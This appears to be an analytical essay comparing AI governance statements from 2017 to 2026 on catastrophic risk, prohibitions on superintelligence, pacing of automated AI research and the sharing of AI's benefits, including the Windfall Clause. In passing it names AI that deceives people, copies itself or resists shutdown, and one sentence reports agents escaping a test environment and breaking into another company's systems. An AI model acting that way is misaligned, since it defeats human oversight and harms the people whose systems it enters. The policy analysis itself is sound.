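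In Seoul in May 2024, ministers used a milder word, "severe", but were much more specific about what it covered. They named AI that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which the risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. China attended but did not sign. At the same summit, 16 companies accepted a conditional prohibition on a small scale. Each promised to set its own thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

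The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 contains no thresholds and no warning of catastrophic harm. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the text concentrates on access to AI, jobs, sustainability and trust. On safety, it commends the earlier summits and notes the companies' commitments. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Stronger language on catastrophic risk might therefore have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

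### A prohibition with two conditions

Eight months after Paris, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for far more than any government had. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

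This reverses the burden of proof. Under Asilomar's principle 21, someone has to show that a risk is large to justify large precautions, whereas the Statement would forbid building superintelligence until its supporters make the case for it. Since both conditions must hold, a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would stay forbidden if the public did not want it. The ban covers development as well as release, so a company could not build such a system for its own use. It has no end date, unlike the six-month pause the institute proposed in 2023.

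Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes his view that it simply requires adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, which resembles the rule that a drug company must show a medicine is safe before selling it. It fits the second condition, on public support, less well, because regulators do not usually ask whether the public wants a new medicine to exist.

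The definition of superintelligence varies. The Statement's preamble describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement replaces "essentially all" with "most" and omits "significantly". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, describes AI that outperforms the entirety of humanity. A system that was slightly better than every person at 60% of cognitive tasks would be superintelligent by the announcement's definition but not by the preamble's. If Nolan's version means humanity working together, the threshold is higher still. These differences matter little in a petition, but in a statute they would determine which training runs were illegal.

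The signatories are unusually varied. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed months before they endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also reports signatures from eight Nobel laureates and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The published totals differ, probably because they date from different times. The Statement's own page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's page for the Asilomar principles shows 106,385 for the Statement.

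The heads of the leading companies did not sign. In *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, Dupré lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk of xAI among the missing names, along with David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Musk had signed the institute's 2023 letter. Their absence isn't surprising, since the preamble notes that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade, and an executive who signed would have been asking governments to forbid the company's own plan.

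In a poll the institute published with the Statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure overstates the result because it counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better measure of opposition and is still a clear majority.

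Critics objected to the timing of the ban and to its lack of detail. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that critics including Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later joined OpenAI, complained that the Statement did not explain how anyone would carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

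### Off-switches and forbidden designs

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 adopts the same prohibition with the same two conditions, and adds rules for systems that are not yet superintelligent. It says powerful AI must have an off-switch that lets operators shut it down promptly, and developers must not build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The ban on self-improvement goes further than Asilomar's principle 22, which would allow self-improving systems under strict controls.

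These rules have a practical advantage over the ban on superintelligence, because an inspector could test today whether an operator can shut a system down, without first defining superintelligence. Governments accepted a mild version of the idea in 2024, when the OECD added to its principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm.

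An off-switch only works if somebody controls every copy of the system, and nobody does once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download. Many companies want to keep that option. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 of them signed a letter in July 2026 called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. That month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly argued that widely available "personal superintelligence" would guard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026). People who fear concentrated power more than uncontrolled AI can therefore see an off-switch as part of the danger. Their concern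 about who would control the switch is reasonable, but they do not explain how anyone would recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### The Rome Declaration

By the summer of 2026 the automation of AI research had become a more immediate worry than superintelligence, and two statements that July dealt with it directly. The first came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, which met from 14 to 16 July on papal land at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has long worked against nuclear weapons, helped to organise the meeting. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes two days of expert panels and working groups before the launch on the third day. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) counts more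 than 200 participants, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, has six principles and never uses the word "superintelligence". Its strictest clause on advanced AI concerns fully automated recursive self-improvement, which "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" unless people have the means to monitor and halt the systems.

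This is a clear improvement on Asilomar's principle 22, which calls for strict measures without naming any. The Rome Declaration requires two, monitoring and a way to stop, before the process begins. It also places a duty on both developers and governments, so a company could not use the lack of a government rule as an excuse. The weak point is the phrase "fully automated". A company whose AI does all the research could keep one engineer to approve each new model and claim that the process is not fully automated, even if the engineer approves everything within minutes.

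Other clauses relate to advanced AI less directly. Under the fourth principle, governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown possible through shared mechanisms, such as verification and evaluations of AI systems. Under the second, developers should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability if the models depart from them. Under the third, an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and there should be a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and control.

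The signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). But the participants adopted the text collectively, so it is hard to tell whether the specialists from AI companies supported each clause. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calling the text "a useful starting point" whose practical value depends on whether governments turn it into rules and developers make their systems transparent.

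### Pacing the Frontier

Twelve days later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask only that the US government support an international effort to build technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The rest of the short text gives the reasons. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and development might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need the option to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist.

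The signatories are asking only for preparation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and reported that "they don't want a pause". The statement doesn't define the tools. They would have to include verification, because no country will slow down if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. Mowshowitz mentions an early result from MIRI that others can reproduce a model's internal activity exactly if its operator reports enough information about its computations. An inspector might use this to confirm what a data centre had been running.

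The signatories matter more here than in most open letters because they build the systems in question. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories, and by 2 August Willison reported 1,324. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

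The employees who signed are still a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers include lawyers and salespeople, who may not have heard of the statement in its first hours, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many researchers disagreed with it. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Almost nobody signed from Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

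Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, Axios reported on 30 July. Three days later, Axios specified that OpenAI researchers had done so. Nobody has said which words they contributed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

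A frontier developer therefore helped to draft a text that imposes a duty on a government and none on frontier developers. A good reason for this is that an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, as one OpenAI signatory pointed out, and that no company can send inspectors into Chinese data centres. But companies could publish how fast their own research is accelerating without an international mechanism, and the statement contains no request that they do so.

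In June, before the statement appeared, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Within days, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statement appeared a week later, and that timing probably helped it attract signatures.

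The signatories agree on less than one might expect from their number. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll wants the world to be ready for a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. The Decoder cites a Google employee who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult. All of them could sign because the statement leaves open whether and when anyone should use the tools. Mowshowitz thinks the text says about as much as it could without losing important signatures. Soares, who wanted it to refer plainly to the option to stop, thinks it plays down the danger.

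Ball's and Amodei's choices show most clearly how this request differs from a prohibition. Ball had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence for its lack of detail, yet he signed "Pacing the Frontier", which is hardly more detailed. He said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that "we need a plan" for how to do it. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" but not the Statement on Superintelligence. Supporting work on a way to slow AI development does not commit anyone to using it, and a company can keep building in the meantime.

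Two months after the Rome Declaration, another letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) hosts on its website, called on the frontier laboratories themselves to set up a pacing framework immediately. The laboratories would negotiate the framework jointly, and independent third parties would have to be able to verify it. The letter adds that this would not replace action by governments.

### Dumfries House and OpenAI's ceiling

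Two of the Dumfries House Principles concern advanced AI. One is a call for prudence at the frontier. The other, in The Straits Times' summary, is that humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Work at the frontier is the only trigger for prudence, and each company can decide how much is enough.

The principle on responsibility is more substantial, but responsibility is not the same as control. A minister can take responsibility for a decision that an AI system in effect made because the minister had no time to check it and no means of understanding it. The principle would be stronger if it required that the responsible person be able to refuse. The Ditchley Foundation also concedes that the principles cannot resolve questions such as "AI's ultimate form", so they leave open whether anyone should build superintelligence, which is the first question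 that the Statement on Superintelligence answers.

OpenAI had taken a more definite position four days earlier in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited human control as a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

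Unlike a prohibition, a ceiling of this kind is based on the assumption that superintelligence will exist, and it limits how far AI can surpass people. In principle, the ceiling could rise over time if people became better at supervising AI or more capable with its help. The gap between AI and human abilities would be hard to measure, since AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they clearly do not think the industry has reached the ceiling yet.

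### Who has to act

The table compares the main texts. "By implication" means that the text does not name the actor, but the duty makes little sense for anyone else.

| Text and date | Issuer | What triggers the clause | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Conference of the Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk; systems designed to improve or copy themselves; work on superintelligence | Developers, by implication | Match precautions to expected harm; apply strict controls; build only for all humanity |
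| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI | OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | None | Researchers, by implication | Keep studying the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Highly capable frontier models | Developers above all, and governments | Make the systems safe; identify shared risks |
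| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Any development of superintelligence | Governments, by implication | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Coalition of US groups | Development of superintelligence; powerful or self-improving systems | Lawmakers and developers | Prohibit the first on the same conditions; require off-switches; forbid some designs |
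| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Fully automated recursive self-improvement | Developers and governments | Neither start nor permit it without the means to monitor and halt it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | None; preparation should begin now | The US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
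| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | Work at the frontier; decisions with great consequences | Developers and users, by implication | Be prudent; keep humans responsible |

Most issuers assign the hardest task to others. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, would give up nothing if the prohibition it proposes became law. OpenAI's Charter is the only statement in the table in which a developer promises to make a sacrifice itself.

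## What do the statements say about sharing the benefits of AI?

Hardly anyone opposes sharing the benefits of AI, so drafters can agree on a clause about it quickly. A clause specific enough to act on is harder to write, because it has to settle who benefits, what they get, who must provide it and by what mechanism. Most drafters have settled only who benefits, usually with a phrase like "all of humanity".

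*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four things that people could be given: the use of AI, the ability to build it, a share of the profits and a say in how companies run it. A student in Nairobi with a free chatbot account has only the first. A company that gives away accounts and a government that taxes the company and sends everyone a cheque could both claim to be sharing the benefits of AI, although their policies are very different.

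### Asilomar and the common good

Three of the Asilomar principles of 2017 deal with benefits. Under principle 14, AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and under principle 15, the prosperity it creates should be shared broadly, "to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23, which also restricts the purposes of superintelligence, adds that it should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution of the state legislature, reproduces all 23 principles and supports them as guiding values for public policy, but sets up no programme for sharing the benefits.

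*AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) places the three clauses on a scale according to how wide a group they refer to. The phrase about one state or organisation excludes only the narrowest group of beneficiaries, such as the owners of a giant internet company, while "all of humanity" includes everyone. "As many people as possible" lies somewhere between, and nobody can apply it without knowing what is possible. Berendt also noted that the wordings allow very different distributions and leave open how people with conflicting ideas of what is good should settle their differences.

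Policies that benefit everyone can still divide the gains very differently. Suppose AI adds $8 trillion a year to the world's income. Under one policy, each of the roughly 8 billion people alive gets $1,000. Under another, each person gets $1 and the owners of a few companies keep the other $7.992 trillion. A company could defend either policy under the first half of principle 14 because both benefit everybody, though $1 would empower almost no one. Principle 15 is stricter because it calls for the prosperity itself to be shared broadly, but the drafters did not say how broadly.

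The drafters may have thought it too early to choose a mechanism. Under principle 2, investors in AI should also fund research on hard questions, including how to increase prosperity through automation while "maintaining people's resources and purpose". Leaving that question to researchers was reasonable in 2017, but principle 15 depends on an answer they have yet to find.

Berendt's wider argument draws on a dispute in political philosophy about how to define the common good. On a substantive view, someone lists the things that are good for everyone, such as clean air or basic rights. On a procedural view, people have to work out the list together through fair deliberation. Berendt thinks a purely substantive account is dangerous, partly because the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all claimed to serve some common good. The Asilomar clauses are closer to the substantive view,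 since they name prosperity as a good that everyone should share. They include no procedure for the intended beneficiaries to object that they want something else.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences on using AI or data science for social good. In the large majority, the partner organisation, such as a city council or a health agency, defined the problem and usually also supplied the data. Only one contribution described a process in which several affected groups had helped to formulate the technical problem, and only one considered how a project's results might change the situation it was studying. Both counts may be too low, because many of the contributions to one conference were slides with little detail. Still, even people who set out to do good with AI seem to have rarely asked the beneficiaries what they needed.

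Berendt uses drugs as an example of how people define the same problem differently. Depending on whom one asks, the problem is that people use drugs, that people sell them, that users commit crimes, that users die early, or that there aren't enough drugs available. Software that predicts where the police will make arrests helps with some of these problems and may make others worse. People in Colombia who suffer from the cartels' power have complained that Western drug consumers do not consider them at all. A clause about benefiting humanity has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the people who decide what counts as a benefit may never meet most of the people meant to receive it.

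### OpenAI's Charter and the end of the profit cap

In the "Broadly Distributed Benefits" section of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests, like a trustee's, but the Charter doesn't give the public a right to sue OpenAI.

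The Charter is clearer than the Asilomar principles about who must act, because OpenAI was writing about itself. It had no mechanism for sharing benefits until the following year, when OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

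OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will also have the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and said it would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

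Whether humanity gained or lost from the restructuring depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the caps, the non-profit might have received very little from a moderately successful company, because investors were paid first. It now owns a quarter of the company and can use some of that money immediately. But if OpenAI made profits on the scale the Charter was written for, the caps would have sent nearly all the profits above them to the non-profit, while the new arrangement gives most of that money to other shareholders. The restructuring therefore weakened the mechanism for sharing benefits in the case where the promise of broad benefit matters most.

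"Democratization", the first of OpenAI's newer principles, could refer to any of the four aims in *Democratising AI*, so it doesn't necessarily commit the company to sharing its profits. A company can democratise the use of its models by lowering prices and still keep all of the profits.

### Inclusive growth and the New Delhi declaration

Governments usually write about "inclusive growth", meaning economic growth that also reaches poorer and less powerful groups. The term appears in the first of the OECD's principles, under which the organisations and individuals involved with AI should pursue outcomes such as lower inequality and the inclusion of under-represented people. In a separate recommendation about work, the OECD says governments should aim to ensure that people share the benefits of AI broadly and fairly. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* reproduces the principles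 in Brazil's national AI strategy, which also begin with inclusive growth.

Unlike the Asilomar clauses, these texts say who must act. Their weakness is that each government is responsible mainly for its own population. If every country made its growth inclusive, poor people in the United States would gain from American AI and poor people in Chad would gain from whatever AI industry Chad had, but the gap between the two countries could still widen.

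In UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021, member states agreed that the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced, so that the latter can also access and share in AI's benefits. This is one of the few clauses that specify which countries owe something to which others. It does not set an amount, and the reports that member states must send UNESCO cover their policies in general, so a rich country that transferred nothing would break no specific promise.

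The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused mainly on access to AI. The host, India, named it the AI Impact Summit and chose a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration describes affordable internet connections as a precondition for using AI. It also refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources, and to a shared collection of AI applications that other countries could copy.

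The New Delhi summit therefore went further than the earlier summits in specifying what people should get and how. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to supply a set amount of computing power or money. A collection of applications is also the cheapest thing to share. A ministry of agriculture could copy a crop-disease tool that worked in India, and farmers might find it very useful, but the ministry would still be just as dependent on the foreign company whose model runs the tool.

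### Concentrated power and shared burdens

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* focuses more on power than on access. Hardin reports that when it came out in March 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warned of AI "concentrating extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines". The declaration has a section on preventing this, and it opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts for AI companies and any development that would irreversibly limit humanity's options. It is also one of the few texts to offer people both a share of AI's benefits and a say in how AI is used, since decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society would need democratic support.

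The declaration's clause on shared prosperity is nearly a copy of Asilomar's principle 15. It states that the benefits and prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly", but leaves out "to benefit all of humanity". Nobody has explained the omission, which may only have been made for length. But because the declaration comes from American groups, the shorter clause can easily be read to mean broad sharing among Americans, which the original wording ruled out.

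Preventing monopoly is also different from sharing income. If five companies split a market that one would have dominated, customers will probably pay less, and no single executive will have as much power. But shareholders could still receive most of the profits, and competition between the companies would not compensate workers who lost their jobs to AI.

Principle 8 of the Dumfries House Principles, as listed by Thesis9, is that the benefits of AI "and its burdens should be shared fairly". King Charles had already called for sharing the benefits in a video message to the Bletchley summit in 2023. He said that those in power must ensure that the benefits "are shared by all", according to the BBC's *AI presents profound challenges, says King Charles*. At the launch in December 2026, he spoke of opportunities for "the entirety of humanity", the Associated Press reported.

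The mention of burdens is new among these texts and is the most useful part of the principle. A data centre can push up local electricity prices and draw on local water, while most of its customers live elsewhere. Its neighbours could receive the same benefits as everyone else and still have good reason to complain. Each principle comes with practical implications, and Thesis9 reports that the text acknowledges the backlash against data centres and warns that infrastructure may prove politically unsustainable if companies build it without involving the community. This warning gives companies a selfish reason to consult people without giving the neighbours a right to compensation or a veto.

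"Fairly" is also a different standard from "broadly". People who agree that a fair split is unequal might still disagree about whether the larger share should go to those who took the financial risk, those whose work trained the models or those who lost their jobs. The next two principles are more specific. They say that AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work and improve education for "the young and the disadvantaged".

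The table applies the four questions to the main clauses.

| Text | Who benefits | What they get | Who must provide it | By what mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles 14, 15 and 23 | As many people as possible; all humanity | Benefit, empowerment and prosperity | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI Charter | All humanity | Not specified | OpenAI | None in the Charter; a profit cap from 2019 to 2025 |
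| OECD AI Principles | People and the planet, especially under-represented groups | Well-being and less inequality | Governments and those who develop or run AI | Left to national policy |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Everyone, including people in the least advanced countries | Access and participation | Member states, above all the most advanced | General reporting, no fixed transfers |
| New Delhi declaration | Everyone | Access to AI resources and applications | Participating governments, if they choose | Voluntary frameworks and a shared collection |
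| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Not stated | Prosperity, and a say in major transitions | Not stated for prosperity | None for prosperity; opposition to monopolies |
| Dumfries House principle 8 | Not stated in the headline | A fair share of benefits and burdens | Not stated in the headline | None in the headline |

The governments were better than the experts and campaigners at naming who must act, because they were writing about themselves. But OpenAI's profit cap, which no longer exists, was the only mechanism in the table that could have moved a large amount of money.

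### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, Oxford researchers O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general mechanism, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extreme. They define profits as income before income taxes and suggest 1% of the world's economic output as a rough threshold for a windfall. OpenAI helped fund the research.

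Signing the clause would be voluntary, but a company that signed would enter a contract that a court could enforce. The contract would be with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the common good.

The amount is calculated like an income tax with rising rates. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, sets out illustrative brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of the profit that falls within its bracket. The brackets are shares of world output, so that they keep pace with the economy. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, and the table shows what a company would owe on a hypothetical annual profit of $2 trillion.

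| Profit as a share of world output | The same bracket in dollars | Rate | Payment on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of the profit. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is $21 each. If the distributor gave all of it to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $210, more than two months' income for many of them. Whether the payment made a substantial difference to anyone would therefore depend on the choice of beneficiaries, which most principles leave at "all of humanity".

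The rate in the second bracket is low so that a company approaching a windfall would make small payments first, which would show that it meant to keep its promise and test whether the system worked. Because no rate is higher than 50%, a company would always gain by earning more.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost a company little, because the profits are so unlikely. They imagine a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount this to the present at about 10% a year, multiply it by the 1% chance, and get a cost of roughly $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. With a rate of exactly 10% and the first payment in 2060, the cost is closer to $1.1 billion, which a large technology company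 could still afford.

The same reasoning supports the claim that the clause is legal in the United States. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion over donations. A court would judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at around $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay at the time.

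This argument weakens as AI advances and a windfall becomes more likely. A company that puts its chance of a windfall at 20% rather than 1% faces an expected cost 20 times as high, and higher still if the windfall would come sooner. Its directors would find the promise harder to justify, and its investors would have more reason to object. Signing was easiest when nobody expected to have to pay, but no frontier developer is known to have signed.

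O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits, which many people would prefer, might be better overall. They suggest that the clause could reduce what a company owes if taxes and the clause together became an unreasonable burden. Their main argument for the clause is that a tax mostly helps the citizens of the country that collects it, while a distributor could send the money anywhere, including to countries that have no AI companies to tax. They also point out that persuading one company is easier than winning a political majority. But a distributor with $170 billion a year would have a bigger budget than most governments, and the people who depended on it could not vote it out.

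They also worry that companies would find ways around the clause. Because of the brackets, one obvious way is to split profits among several companies. Five separate companies that each earned $400 billion would owe $2.8 billion each, or $14 billion in total, while one company that earned the whole $2 trillion would owe $170.8 billion. This difference is partly intentional, because the clause is meant for extreme concentration of wealth. However, a group of companies with the same owners could avoid most of the payment unless the contract required them to add up their profits.

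The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes the more basic criticism that the clause takes effect only after AI has made one company extraordinarily rich, by which time the company might be powerful enough to renegotiate. The Project, a non-profit that works on technology governance, would rather spread ownership and opportunity early enough to prevent such inequality. The two approaches are compatible, though, and a promise about extreme profits would still be useful if prevention failed.

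### What a profit trigger misses

Under the Windfall Clause, a successful AI company owes nothing if it makes no profit. For example, a company's sales could grow tenfold in a year to $60 billion, but it would still make a loss if it spent $62 billion, mostly on computing power.

It would owe nothing even if computing power were free, because payments start only when profit exceeds $120 billion. Its products could change how millions of people work without it paying anything to those who end up worse off as a result.

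If a company rents computing power, much of its potential profit would go to cloud providers and chipmakers, which may not have signed anything. A company that spends everything it earns on growth has no profit to share, so a clause based on profit wouldn't apply to it, however large it became.

Shareholders can also get rich before the company makes a profit. If investors expect large profits later, the shares can rise tenfold while the company is still losing money, and the owners can sell some of them. The clause would not apply to that gain, because it covers only the company's own profit.

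The Windfall Clause would therefore be a poor way to carry out a general promise of shared prosperity, though this doesn't refute its use in the rare and extreme case its designers intended. A promise based on shares would capture some of what the clause misses. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and they could donate shares even in a year when the company made no profit. But the pledge depends on them as individuals, and they would choose who benefits.

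### Public funds and international sharing

The companies' recent proposals for public funds are also based on ownership. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas for governments to consider, depending on how much AI disrupts the economy. Its ideas for more severe disruption included new taxes on AI and national wealth funds that would own stakes in AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for the United States that would invest in long-term assets linked to the growth of AI and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

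These proposals explain how benefits would be shared better than any statement of principles does. A fund that owned shares could gain from a company's growth before the company made a profit. But the proposals leave the obligation with governments, and OpenAI did not promise to put a specific share of its own equity into the fund. The group of beneficiaries has also narrowed, from all humanity in OpenAI's Charter to American citizens in its proposed fund.

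Canada's policy shows the same tendency. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the country's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and its accompanying fund as ways to support national research while keeping the intellectual property and economic value inside Canada. This is a reasonable aim for a Canadian government, but if every country with computing power does the same, countries without any will get very little. According to the paper, the value of AI-driven science is likely to concentrate in a few rich companies and dominant states if markets or national security determine where it goes.

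*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications between countries, along with training and technical support for developing countries. It draws on existing arrangements, such as the World Health Organization's assistance programmes and the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

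TRIPS is a discouraging precedent. Since 1995 it has required rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, which have complained for years about how little they received. The rule binds governments, but the technology belongs to companies that are free to ignore the incentives. Private companies own most AI too, so a treaty modelled on TRIPS would probably have the same problem.

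Rich countries are more likely to share if they get something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals in which benefit sharing would persuade states that have no leading AI companies to join a safety agreement. It also cites a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, in which Claire Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing could appeal to leading states too, because it would help their companies win more of the world market. In one of the proposals, an international body would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

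Making access to AI depend on a country's certification gives both sides a reason to keep the bargain, which an appeal to solidarity does not. But it also turns the benefits of AI into a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that they belong to all humanity. People in a country that failed its certification would lose access because of their government's decisions, and they might be the people who needed it most.

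### When wider access raises the risk

Benefit sharing can conflict with safety, because some AI systems can be used for both good and harm. A model that helps a hospital laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. One careless or malicious user could cause a disaster, so each new user adds to the risk. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that the risks from biology and from recursive self-improvement may prevent AI-driven science from being fully open.

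A single statement can call for both caution and shared benefits, and these can conflict. A developer that followed the Dumfries House Principles would have to be prudent at the frontier and also share the benefits fairly, and the headlines do not rank the two. Asilomar's principle 14 says AI should empower as many people as possible, but empowering people also makes them more able to do damage.

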